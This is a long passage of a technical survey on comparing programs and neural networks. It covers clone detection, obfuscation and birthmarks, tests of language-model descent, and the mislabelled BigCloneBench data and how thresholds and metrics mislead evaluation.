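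| First-layer neurons | Mostly the same form, with extra terms in some normal-attention neurons | Same form, but different relation between the phases |
| Frequencies | Vary between seeds | Vary between seeds |
| First-layer geometry | Mostly discs in both | Disc and torus |
| Abstract algorithm | Same | Same |

Some differences in frequency come only from how the inputs are numbered. McCracken and colleagues renumber the inputs so that any chosen frequency becomes 1, much as a clone detector replaces a variable's name. For *n* = 59, multiplying by 7 and taking remainders turns a network's frequencies of 3, 17 and 44 into 21, 1 and 13. No renumbering turns them into 1, 2 and 3, so some differences between sets of frequencies are not due to numbering.

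The level of description matters for larger models too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B used one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. The mechanism consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The paper warns that calling this "the addition circuit" hides several interacting parts. Researchers could fairly count it as one mechanism or as six.

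### Facts and definitions

Part of the dispute over Clock and Pizza is the factual question of whether a normal-attention network's first layer relies on terms that depend on *a* + *b*. Most of the evidence suggests that it relies on separate waves in *a* and *b*. Researchers could settle how much the *a* + *b* terms matter by deleting them and measuring how the scores change.

No experiment of this kind can decide whether a disc and a torus belong to the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as one family because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. They suggest that all the networks approximate one map, from the torus point (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) to the circle point

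(*x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₄, *x*₁*x*₄ + *x*₂*x*₃).

This is the Clock formula. By that standard, a pure Clock and a pure Pizza would count as the same algorithm even if both occurred, so the claim of a single algorithm doesn't depend on whether the Clock exists.

Software engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether a changed program is a Type-3 or a Type-4 clone. The two algorithms can be written as short Python procedures:

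```python
def clock(a, b, n):
    w = 2 * pi / n
    x = cos(w*a) * cos(w*b) - sin(w*a) * sin(w*b)
    y = sin(w*a) * cos(w*b) + cos(w*a) * sin(w*b)
    scores = [x * cos(w*c) + y * sin(w*c) for c in range(n)]
    return scores.index(max(scores))

def pizza(a, b, n):
    w = 2 * pi / n
    x = cos(w*a) + cos(w*b)
    y = sin(w*a) + sin(w*b)
    scores = [abs(x * cos(w*c/2) + y * sin(w*c/2)) for c in range(n)]
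    return scores.index(max(scores))
```

`clock` and `pizza` both return the right answer for every pair when *n* = 59. (The last step of `pizza` is simpler than the one that trained networks usually learn.) If a detector ignores the procedures' names, three of the six lines match. One engineer could call `pizza` an edited copy of `clock`, which makes it Type 3. Another could call it a different way of computing the same function, which makes it Type 4. They disagree only about how much editing Type 3 allows. The parallel with networks applies only to this boundary between Type 3 and Type 4, since separately trained networks are not copies of each other.

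The difference between a disc network and a torus network matters for predicting which sums will fail first when noise disturbs the activations, but not if you only need correct sums. On a single circle with *n* = 59, the disc's vectors range in length from 0.05 to 2, so noise can easily overwhelm the shortest, while every point on the torus is the same distance from the centre.

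## Recognising copies that have been changed or disguised

Most clone detectors are not designed to catch copies that someone has deliberately disguised. Plagiarists and software thieves disguise copies mainly by *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it looks different but behaves the same. Engineers who look for these copies need properties that survive rewriting, and so do researchers who trace which language models were derived from others.

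### Layout, data and control

Researchers usually sort obfuscations by a scheme that Christian Collberg and colleagues proposed in 1997. Layout obfuscation removes what a human reader relies on, such as meaningful names and comments. Data obfuscation changes how a program stores its values, for instance by encrypting text or replacing a constant with a calculation. Control obfuscation changes the path a program takes through its statements, often by adding code that never runs. This version of `total` combines all three:

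```python
def q7(a):
    k = 6 * 7 - 42                          # a disguised zero
    for z in a:
        if len(a) * (len(a) + 1) % 2 == 1:  # never true
            k = k - z
        else:
            k = k + z
    return k
```

The product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the subtraction never runs. A person who notices this can delete the branch, but an automatic tool may not be able to work it out.

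*Are our clone detectors good enough?* (2023) tested nine detectors on about 524,000 pairs of Java methods, with one method in each pair obfuscated. Most of the pairs were clones that already differed before the obfuscation, because thieves often adapt code before they disguise it. Simple layout and data changes sometimes hurt detection more than complex changes did, and combining disguises was not always more effective than using one.

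### What a birthmark must do

A *birthmark* is a property of a program that should survive rewriting. *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks* (Myles and Collberg, 2004) formally defines *f*(*p*) as a birthmark of program *p* if the method *f* uses only *p* itself, and if *f*(*p*) = *f*(*q*) whenever *q* is a copy of *p*. Unlike a watermark, which the owner has to add before release, a birthmark is already in the program. IBM once used one in court, citing the order in which a program saved and restored the processor's registers as evidence that someone had copied IBM's code.

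A good birthmark has two properties:

- *Resilience*: if *p*′ is a rewritten version of *p* that behaves the same, then *f*(*p*) = *f*(*p*′).
- *Credibility*: if two programmers write *p* and *q* independently, then *f*(*p*) ≠ *f*(*q*), even if both programs do the same task.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. The full text of a long program is credible, because two people would almost never write the same text independently, but it isn't resilient, because renaming one variable changes it. A program's function is perfectly resilient, but all correct sorting programs have the same function, even if they were written independently. Researchers therefore calculate a similarity score instead of requiring an exact match, and accept some missed copies and some false matches.

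A *static* birthmark is computed from a program's code without running the program. Myles and Collberg proposed one in 2005 that collects every run of *k* consecutive instructions. If a program consists of the instructions load, load, add, store, jump and *k* is 3, the birthmark has three runs: load-load-add, load-add-store and add-store-jump. Inserting a useless instruction between add and store destroys the last two. *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java* (Schuler, Dallmeier and Lindig, 2007) reports that Myles and Collberg's method beat earlier static birthmarks but that some known obfuscations still affected it strongly.

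### Birthmarks from running programs

A *dynamic* birthmark describes what a program does while it runs. Myles and Collberg's 2004 method records the program's whole path:

1. Number the jumps between blocks of code, run the program on a chosen input, and write down the numbers. A loop that takes one branch twice and then another branch twice might leave the trace 1 2 3 4 7 2 3 4 7 2 5 6 7 2 5 6 7 8.
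2. Replace repeated stretches with symbols. If A stands for 2 3 4 7 and B for 2 5 6 7, the trace becomes 1 A A B B 8.
3. Draw this as a graph, in which the whole trace points to its parts, and A and B point to theirs.
4. Delete the individual numbers and keep the rest of the graph, which shows the pattern of repetition.

The similarity of two programs is the share of the first graph that also appears in the second. Myles and Collberg made 34 obfuscated versions of a small word-counting program, and every version scored 100 percent. Older static birthmarks did much worse. One, which lists a class's variables and their starting values, fell to 0 percent when the researchers combined five obfuscations.

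The birthmark's credibility was tested by comparing programs that use a loop with programs that use recursion. The two factorial programs were 50 percent similar, and the two Fibonacci programs were 7 percent similar. This was an easy test because the programs in each pair had different structures. If two programmers independently wrote the same short loop, their programs would probably produce the same path, and the birthmark would wrongly suggest copying.

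The method was no longer perfectly resilient when Schuler and colleagues tried it on Sixlegs, a larger program that reads PNG images. One of the obfuscators that had not changed the word counter's birthmark reduced the similarity between Sixlegs and its disguised copy to 0.08.

Their own birthmark instead records how a program uses Java's standard library. It lists the calls each library object receives, in order, and divides each list into short overlapping sequences. For example, if a stack receives pop, empty, peek and peek, the sequences of two calls are pop-empty, empty-peek and peek-peek. The birthmark is the set of these sequences from all objects, and the similarity score is the Jaccard index of two programs' sets. An obfuscator can rename and rearrange a program's own procedures, but it can't rename the library's, and the program still needs their results.

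Schuler and colleagues tested birthmarks made from sequences of five calls on six PNG readers and six programs that read XML files. For ten of the twelve, every obfuscated version had the same birthmark as the original. The birthmarks of the other two varied slightly even between runs of the same version, because those programs do several things at once. Different PNG readers had similarity scores of at most 0.26 with each other.

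The XML programs had higher scores because they all use a standard interface that requires certain calls in a certain order. Ignoring those calls lowered one pair's score from 0.24 to 0. A common specification can therefore make independent programs look related. A thief could defeat this birthmark by copying parts of the library into the stolen program and obfuscating them too, though the program would then be larger and harder to maintain.

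### Plagiarism after automatic rewriting

Students once had to disguise copied programs by hand, which could take longer than doing the assignment. Automatic tools and language models can now do this for them. JPlag, a widely used plagiarism detector, looks for matching runs of tokens and ignores short ones. If it ignores runs of fewer than nine tokens, an attacker can insert a useless statement after every eight tokens and reduce the similarity score to zero, even though all the original code is still there.

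Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested two defences in over four million comparisons between programs. The first, *token sequence normalisation*, works before JPlag compares anything:

1. Record which values each part of the program reads and changes.
2. Use this to build a graph similar to a program dependence graph.
3. Delete code that has no effect on the program's behaviour.
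4. Write out the remaining tokens in a standard order that respects the dependencies.

The second defence, *subsequence match merging*, runs after JPlag has found its matches. It joins neighbouring matches separated by a gap and repeats this until it can't join any more. It needs no information about what kind of edit caused the gap.

The table shows results for 626 student programs that play noughts and crosses. Each number is the median similarity of disguised copies to their sources, minus the median similarity of unrelated programs, in percentage points. A negative number means that the copies looked less like their sources than unrelated programs looked like each other.

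| Disguise | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting useless statements | −0.8 | 93.4 | 14.5 | 91.6 |
| Refactoring | 7.8 | 7.0 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 31.2 | 30.1 |

Normalisation nearly eliminates the effect of inserted statements but doesn't help with *refactoring*, which restructures code without changing its behaviour. Across all the collections, the largest gap after an insertion attack was 99.65 points, up from 19.59 with JPlag alone. (Sağlam and Schmid describe 99.65 points as the increase, but the largest increase was about 94 points, in the collection above.) The defences widened the gap by up to 22 points for refactoring and 19 for rewriting by GPT-4, and raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by less than 7 points.

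*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) presents Nocte, a tool designed to reverse refactorings. Nocte converts each program into a *code property graph*, which combines the syntax tree with the program's dependencies and order of evaluation. It then applies 14 rules, each as often as possible. One rule turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop, another replaces a variable that the program uses only once with its value, and others delete empty methods. In one example, a program with a `for` loop and a disguised copy with a `while` loop end up as the same six lines.

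Against refactoring, Nocte produced gaps of 76 to 92 points, compared with 23 to 39 for match merging, but the attack used only refactorings that Nocte can address. Nocte made almost no difference against rewriting by GPT-4, which doesn't follow a fixed list of changes and may alter a program's behaviour. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4 and can probably disguise programs more thoroughly.

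Sağlam and Schmid also had GPT-4 write programs from the assignment descriptions alone. The median similarity between these programs was 20 to 33 percent, compared with 0 to 6 percent between programs by different students. The GPT-4 programs were similar because they had the same author, even though none was copied from another. Language models that learn from similar data can also resemble each other without copying.

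### Testing descent from weights

Anyone who downloads a language model's weights can modify them and publish the result under a new name. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parent. A test of descent needs the same two properties as a software birthmark, by analogy. It should recognise modified copies, and it should not link independently trained models.

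Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that a fine-tune keeps its parent's order of neurons. If two models instead started from independent random weights, the existing order should match no better than a random one. The simplest version of their test works like this:

1. Measure the similarity between the weights of the two models.
2. Shuffle the neurons of the first model in a way that leaves its function unchanged, and measure the similarity again.
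3. Repeat this *T* times and count how many shuffled versions match the second model at least as well as the original did.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by *T* + 1.

The result is a *p-value*, the probability of a match at least this good if the models are independent. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.01. The researchers also developed faster versions of the test that can give much lower values. They tested 21 models with the same architecture (210 pairs) and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For one of the fine-tuned models, the additional training amounted to more than a third of its parent's original training.

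This test fails if someone shuffles a stolen model's neurons before publishing it, a disguise that *FNF* (2026) also describes. Zhu and colleagues' second test allows for this. In many language models, each MLP block calculates two sets of values, called *gate* and *up*, and multiplies them neuron by neuron, so anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way. The test pairs the neurons of two models twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values, and checks whether the pairings agree. If the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree only by chance.

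The second test also recognised all the related pairs, and its results for 141 independent pairs looked like valid p-values. It still worked when the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 MLP blocks with a new block trained to imitate the original. It could also identify which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights. On a small benchmark, it found the right parent for all 13 derived models and made no false accusations in 107 comparisons between unrelated ones. It can also analyse merged models, whose weights are roughly a weighted average of their parents' weights:

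*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights, each *x* is the same sample from one parent, and the *α*'s add up to 1. The best-fitting *α*'s estimate the proportions in which the parents were merged. In one merge with published proportions, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

### Similar activations without common descent

Other tests compare activations, which don't depend on how someone has arranged the weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that unrelated models can also score high on such a test. Seven models with no common ancestor averaged 0.69 on the corrected version of CKA. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike.

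They then compared six tests of descent on 56 models from seven families. Each test counted a pair of models as related if the pair scored at least 0.5. The table shows four of the tests. Its last four columns give the scores between original models and modified copies. These scores should all be at least 0.5.

| What the test compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared | After heavy fine-tuning | After pruning | After merging | After reordering |
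|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 92% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.02–0.03 | 1.00 | 0.04–0.09 |
| Products of weight matrices | 94% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.29–0.57 | 0.93–0.95 | 1.00 |
| Activations, by CKA | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.42–1.00 | 0.89–0.93 | 1.00 |
| Changes between layers | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.80–0.81 | 1.00 |

The CKA test labelled every pair as related, so it found all the related pairs but misclassified all the unrelated ones. The other two activation-based tests correctly identified only 2 and 29 percent of the unrelated pairs. A high score after fine-tuning or reordering is weak evidence that two models are related if unrelated models also get high scores.

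The last row is Tang and colleagues' own method. They give a model 200 texts and measure how much each layer changes the activations. If *h* is the list of activations before a layer and *h*′ the list after it, the main measure is

‖*h*′ − *h*‖ / ‖*h*‖.

They also record how this ratio changes from layer to layer and how far the activations have moved in total since the first layer. These are all lengths, so reordering the network's axes doesn't change them.

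The perfect result may not hold more generally. None of the seven families was a retraining of another from a new seed, so the method might be detecting the training recipe instead of common descent. Zhu and colleagues checked their own tests for this problem by training two models with the same design and data but different seeds, and the tests did not classify the models as related.

### Testing descent from outputs

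Many companies let users see only a model's answers, but simply measuring how closely two models' predictions agree doesn't work well for detecting copies. By this measure, Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models than to CodeLlama, which was fine-tuned from it.

More elaborate tests do better. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested 176 models with a statistical method by Nikolic and colleagues that uses only the models' outputs. The method identified 146 of 160 derived models and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

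*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of one developer's training data to test whether a suspect model is independent of that developer's model. Models tend to memorise text from late in training better than text from early on, so if the suspect model's memorisation follows that order, the two models are unlikely to be independent. The test needs at least part of the training order, and either a lot of output from the suspect model or the retraining of several models.

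### Distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It copies behaviour without copying weights, much as a programmer might reimplement a program after watching what it does. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test of weights can detect it, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student and its teacher as independent if they started from different random weights. If a developer fine-tunes one open model on another model's answers, a test of weights can identify the model that was fine-tuned but not the one that supplied the answers.

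Comparing outputs might detect distillation, but it may not reliably distinguish distillation from copying the weights, because the student is trained to produce outputs like the teacher's.

A student network trained by distillation may not learn its teacher's mechanism. On Liao and Liang's original documents, for example, choosing the latest value and choosing the rarest value give the same answers, so a student trained only on a teacher's answers could learn either rule. Distillation makes the two networks more likely to compute the same function, at least on the training inputs, but a researcher would still have to test whether they share a mechanism.

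### Why a good test of descent is a bad test of mechanism

Birthmarks are unsuitable for comparing mechanisms because they are required to be credible. *Birthmarks*, an online guide to the subject, says that a credible birthmark distinguishes independently created programs even if their specifications are the same. Similarly, *Stemma* (2026), which traces descent from models' answers, counts two models as unrelated even if they are similar in architecture, training or performance. A test of mechanism has to match two independently trained networks if they have learned the same algorithm.

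| Pair of networks | Correct result for descent | Correct result for algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a copy with reordered neurons | Related | Same |
| Two seeds that learned the same algorithm | Unrelated | Same |
| A model and a fine-tune that switched algorithms | Related | Different |
| Two seeds that learned different algorithms | Unrelated | Different |

In the second and third rows, the correct answers about descent and about the algorithm differ, so a test that is always right about descent must be wrong about the algorithm in those cases. A researcher who used a lineage test to check whether mechanisms are universal would always conclude that they aren't, because the test would count every network trained from a new seed as unrelated.

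Descent is still useful evidence that two networks share a mechanism. A fine-tune starts with its parent's mechanism and often keeps much of it, as Prakash and colleagues found with Llama-7B. Unchanged layers are stronger evidence, because they still perform the same calculation on any given input. But the input they receive may have changed, and a later layer may no longer use their output.

Independently trained models apparently learn similar representations, which makes activation-based lineage tests unreliable. This similarity doesn't show that the models share a mechanism, because they could reach those representations in different ways. Tang and colleagues found that the sizes of the models' layer-by-layer changes differ. That doesn't prove that their algorithms differ, though, since one network might do in two layers what another does in one.

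### A limit from cryptography

An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its function. A perfect one would leave no practical way to recover the program's original algorithm. In 2001, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues defined a form of this called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. An obfuscator meets the definition if, given any two programs with the same size and function, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers have since found ways to build such obfuscators, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

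This limits what birthmarks can do. Suppose a birthmark *f* is quick to compute and completely resilient, so that *f*(*O*(*P*)) = *f*(*P*) and *f*(*O*(*Q*)) = *f*(*Q*). If *f*(*P*) and *f*(*Q*) were different, anyone could compute *f* on an obfuscated program and find out whether it came from *P* or *Q*. This is impossible under the definition, so *f*(*P*) and *f*(*Q*) must be equal.

A birthmark that survives every disguise can't distinguish between programs with the same size and function. It would give the same result for bubble sort and mergesort, and for a stolen program and an independently written one that does the same job. A difference in size wouldn't help, because a programmer can add useless code to the shorter program before obfuscating it. Any credible, practical birthmark must therefore fail against some disguises.

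The same limit applies to networks, because one pass through a transformer is also a calculation of fixed size. The weights of two networks could contain obfuscated versions of different algorithms for the same function, and no efficient test could tell which was which. This obstacle differs from Rice's theorem because we already know that the functions are the same and are only trying to tell the methods apart.

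But the limit concerns the original algorithm. An obfuscated bubble sort reaches its answer by a long and convoluted calculation that isn't bubble sort in any ordinary sense. Two obfuscated programs might reasonably count as sharing that new mechanism.

### Does ordinary training hide algorithms?

Ordinary training probably doesn't produce this kind of disguise. Cryptographers design obfuscators to hide differences, and the resulting programs are far too large and slow for normal use. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, and usually nothing rewards it for making one algorithm look like another.

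Experiments also suggest that training doesn't act as a perfect obfuscator. Sun and Toneva could tell sorting transformers from duplicate-finding ones, and researchers could see the circles in networks that learn modular addition. Neither result would have been possible if training had perfectly obfuscated the networks. But Sun and Toneva trained their transformers to follow known algorithms, and the addition networks were small. Large models may be hard to understand for other reasons, such as features that overlap in the same neurons. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the ways to change a large model's weights without changing its outputs, so researchers can't test a method against every possible disguise.

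Someone can also train a model to hide its origin. Tang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew exactly how their test worked and fine-tuned two models to lower their scores. The scores fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the attacker's own texts, but stayed above the 0.5 threshold on texts the attacker had not seen. Stronger attacks mostly damaged the models' abilities. The defence worked because the test texts were secret, so a test of mechanism that always used the same published prompts would not have that protection.

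## Setting thresholds and checking the judge against known cases

Methods for comparing programs or networks usually produce a number, such as an overlap of 0.39 between two circuits, and someone has to decide which numbers count as a match. The usual way to decide is to try the method on pairs for which the right answer is known. Clone researchers have long done this, but their most commonly used test pairs turned out to be mostly mislabeled.

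### How BigCloneBench got its labels

The creators of BigCloneBench wanted to measure how many clones a traditional detector finds, which requires a large set of known clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe how they built one from 250 million lines of Java:

1. Choose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and write one or more example methods for each.
2. Search the code for methods that might perform each task. For copying a file, containing both "read" and "write" was enough.
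3. Ask judges whether each method performs the task. They accepted about 15,000 methods and rejected about 62,000. In 88 percent of cases, only one judge looked at the method.
4. Label any two accepted methods for the same task as a clone pair.

The collection's creators counted all the example and accepted methods for a task as clones of each other, without checking individual pairs. For copying a file, the six example methods and 3,084 accepted ones produced 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 pairs, or about 4.8 million. The whole collection has 8.9 million clone pairs but only 288,367 non-clone pairs, because its creators paired the rejected methods only with the example methods.

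The instructions let judges accept a method that also did unrelated things. One accepted method uploads a file to a server, which involves copying it, so it forms a clone pair with every other method accepted for copying a file. Pairing also increases the share of errors, because if the task is the main purpose of only a quarter of the accepted methods, about a sixteenth of the pairs join two such methods.

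Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 pairs from the category with the least text in common, which contains 95 percent of the clone pairs. They judged separately whether both methods had the same main purpose, then discussed the 42 pairs on which they disagreed. Only 27 pairs passed. After weighting the tasks by size, they estimated that 93.9 percent of such pairs have the wrong label, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 91.5 to 96.2. (The estimate leaves out pairs that include an example method.)

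The figure depends on their definition of a clone, and would be lower if sharing a minor task were enough. But it is still 84.4 percent if all 42 disputed pairs count as clones. Some labels are wrong under any definition. Both researchers found that 219 of the 779 methods in the sample didn't perform the task they were labelled with at all. Of two methods labelled as transposing a matrix, one calculates distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

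They also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and concluded that wrong labels could weaken the claims of 128. This doesn't show that any particular paper is wrong. They didn't question the use of BigCloneBench for clones of Types 1 to 3.

### How detectors could still score above 90 percent

Many of these papers report an F1 above 90 percent. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

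In the released version of BigCloneBench, 96.9 percent of the labelled pairs count as clones. A detector that classifies every pair as a clone therefore has a precision of 96.9 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 98.4 percent.

Some researchers avoid this by using equal numbers of clones and non-clones, but other shortcuts remain. Two methods that both copy a file somewhere in their code often use similar names, even if their main purposes differ. A detector can learn to recognise the names and still be scored as correct against the labels. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite an experiment in which a simple model that used only names did about as well as leading neural detectors. In that experiment, hiding the names lowered the F1 of three neural detectors by 16 to 27 percent.

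The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is harder to inflate than F1. It measures the correlation between a detector's yes-or-no answers and the labels, so a detector that always gives the same answer scores 0. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested a model that converts code into lists of numbers and compares them. On the full collection, its best F1 was 98 percent, with a threshold so low that the model accepted every pair. Its MCC was at most 0.19.

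Agreement between judges can be inflated in the same way. GPT-4o agreed with the two researchers on 97 percent of the 406 pairs, but a judge that always answered "not a clone" would have agreed with them on 93 percent. The comparison was still useful, because GPT-4o's explanations led the researchers to correct two of their labels. In one case, they had missed a bug in a method that tests for palindromes.

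### Detectors that learn from examples

A learned clone detector is a neural network trained on labelled pairs of code fragments. CodeBERT processes both fragments together and produces one vector for the pair, which a final layer classifies. ASTNN splits each fragment's syntax tree into smaller trees, encodes them, and combines them into one vector per fragment. It classifies the pair using the difference between the two vectors. CodeGrid places the tokens on a grid that preserves the code's layout and processes the grid like an image.

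Researchers usually divide the labelled pairs at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain clones for the same tasks, so a detector can do well by learning what code for a particular task, such as copying files, looks like. In *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on new tasks. They took 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 BigCloneBench tasks, trained each detector on 22 tasks and tested it on the one left out. They also trained detectors on all 23 tasks and tested them on SemanticCloneBench, whose clones are answers to the same question on the programming site Stack Overflow. The table shows F1 in percent.

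| Detector | Tasks seen in training | One task left out | Tested on SemanticCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 | 65.2 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 |

Across all three tests, including one with detectors trained on SemanticCloneBench and tested on BigCloneBench, F1 fell by an average of 31 percentage points. The F1 scores in the last column are even worse than they look, because half of the test pairs were clones and always answering "clone" would give an F1 of 66.7 percent. The detectors' accuracy on those pairs was between 49 and 51 percent, no better than guessing.

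Part of the drop may be due to sampling, because the figures for familiar tasks are from the detectors' original papers, which used different samples of the data. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul add that wrong labels could also have influenced the drop.

Large language models' F1 fell by only 3 points on average when the examples in the prompt came from a different task. But their F1 started at 63 to 70 percent, and some of their correct rejections would have been scored as errors because of BigCloneBench's labels. The models, such as GPT-4o, were also much weaker than current ones.

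### Rewriting the known cases

You can test a detector without collecting new labels by rewriting one member of each pair in a way that preserves its behaviour. The correct verdict should stay the same. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, used 51 kinds of rewrite, such as renaming variables, changing `a < b` to `b > a` and turning one kind of loop into another. They ran 1,165 programs before and after rewriting and found no difference in behaviour.

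The study tested 14 detectors on three collections of code. The specialised detectors had an F1 above 90 percent in 25 of the tests, and rewriting the code lowered it by at least 10 points in 21 of these. On programs from the Google Code Jam contest, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 94 to 20 percent. Changing 15 names in one program, including variable names, made CodeBERT reject all 21 clone pairs it had previously recognised. General language models that received the code in a prompt did better on the rewritten contest programs, scoring 58 to 91 percent.

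A small drop in F1 can also hide a complete failure. On BigCloneBench, ASTNN's F1 fell only from 95.9 to 88.6 percent, but it now labeled 98.6 percent of the non-clones as clones. The published figures imply that about four-fifths of the test pairs were clones, so always answering "clone" would also have produced an F1 of about 88.6 percent.

### Why no threshold suits every collection

Xu and colleagues distinguish two reasons F1 can fall. The detector may no longer score clones higher than non-clones, or it may still rank them well while the scores shift across the threshold. The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen clone pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-clone pair, so random guessing gives 0.5.

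On the Google Code Jam programs, rewriting the code reduced the AUC of seven specialised detectors to between 0.37 and 0.57, which no choice of threshold can fix. Jev, a prompted system that returns a score, had a poorly chosen threshold instead. On rewritten code from BigCloneBench, its AUC was 0.83, but its F1 was only 38 percent at the fixed threshold of 0.5. The best threshold would have raised its F1 to 78 percent, but finding that threshold required the correct labels.

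The best threshold also varies between collections. For the model that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested, the threshold with the highest MCC on a balanced version of BigCloneBench was 0.19. The same threshold gave an MCC of 0.98 on one other collection but 0.36 on another, where a higher threshold would have separated clones from non-clones perfectly. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues likewise found that the settings of their 30 tools didn't transfer between data sets.

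Even within one collection, the best threshold can depend on the programming language. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing detector did best with a threshold of 0.55 for C#, 0.75 for Java, 0.85 for Python and 0.90 for C. The paper's own detector reached an F1 of 87 to 98 percent in these languages, also using the best threshold for each. Choosing thresholds this way requires labelled examples in each language.

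The same similarity threshold can also give different results with different models. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) studied programs that run on blockchains. The researchers had a language model summarise each piece of code, used three models to measure the similarity between summaries, and counted a similarity above 0.8 as a clone. One model found 31 percent of the clones and correctly rejected 84 percent of the non-clones. Another found 93 percent of the clones but rejected none of the non-clones.

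Sağlam and Schmid argue that fixed thresholds are a poor way to evaluate plagiarism detectors, because researchers have to choose them after seeing the results and can favour one tool. They instead compare the scores of plagiarised pairs with those of unrelated pairs from the same assignment. In their data, the median similarity JPlag gives to unrelated programs is about 16 percent for a board game assignment and about zero for one on graph algorithms. A score of 16 percent is therefore suspicious in the graph assignment but normal in the board game one.

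Scores for networks need the same kind of comparison. Tang and colleagues' unrelated models had an average CKA of about 0.7, so a score of 0.7 between two language models is not unusually high, even though the scale ends at 1.

### When true matches are rare

A test that separates matches from non-matches well can still report mostly false matches if true matches are rare. Suppose two networks have 1,000 attention heads each, and a researcher compares every head in one with every head in the other. Of the million pairs, 500 are true matches. If the test finds 90 percent of these and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest, it reports 450 true matches and about 10,000 false ones.

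| | Pairs | Accepted by the test |
|---|---|---|
| True matches | 500 | 450 |
| Other pairs | 999,500 | 9,995 |

The precision is 450 / (450 + 9,995), or about 4 percent. On a balanced set of 500 matches and 500 non-matches, the same test would accept 450 matches and 5 non-matches, for a precision of 99 percent. In general,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is the recall, *f* is the share of non-matches that the test accepts, and *b* is the *base rate*, meaning the share of all pairs that are true matches. To reach a precision of 90 percent in this example, the test could accept only about one non-match in 20,000.

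Keeping only the best-scoring partner for each head would reduce the 10,445 reports to at most 1,000. But if every head has at most one true partner, half of the heads in the first network have none, and this method could still assign them one. It is better to use the faster test as a filter and then check the remaining pairs by exchanging activations, which is far less work than checking a million pairs.

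Researchers rarely know the base rate in advance, so they can't calculate precision from a balanced test. They can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the reported matches, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul recommend for clone detectors.

### Known cases for networks

These lessons from clone detection suggest a way to check a method for comparing networks, though this proposal rests on analogy and is not an established standard.

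| Known case | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A network and a copy with rearranged weights | Identical | Whether the method ignores differences that don't matter |
| Two circuit searches on one network | The highest score to expect in practice | How much the search itself varies |
| A trained network and an untrained one, or one trained on another task | Low | How much similarity arises without a shared mechanism |
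| Two networks with the same outputs but different algorithms | Lower than for two networks with the same algorithm | Whether the method measures more than behaviour |

A researcher can make a rearranged copy of a network by applying any weight symmetry, such as reordering the neurons. Any fall in the score beyond rounding error then comes from a fault in the method.

It is best to try several kinds of change. Xu and colleagues rewrote the same `for` loops once as `while` loops and once as `do-while` loops. Each version lowered CodeBERT's F1 by about one point on the Google Code Jam programs, but the overlap between the two sets of new errors was only 0.38, so using one kind of rewrite would have missed many of the failures.

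**Repeated searches.** The average overlap of 0.39 between Bayat Makou and colleagues' repeated searches of Pythia-1.4B is a more realistic ceiling than 1 for comparing two models of this kind. A researcher can put a score *s* on a scale from the floor to the ceiling:

(*s* − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a ceiling of 0.39 and an invented floor of 0.15, a score of 0.33 rescales to (0.33 − 0.15)/(0.39 − 0.15) = 0.75. The spread of scores matters as well as the averages. If repeated searches on one network give scores from 0.30 to 0.45, a score of 0.33 is no evidence of a difference.

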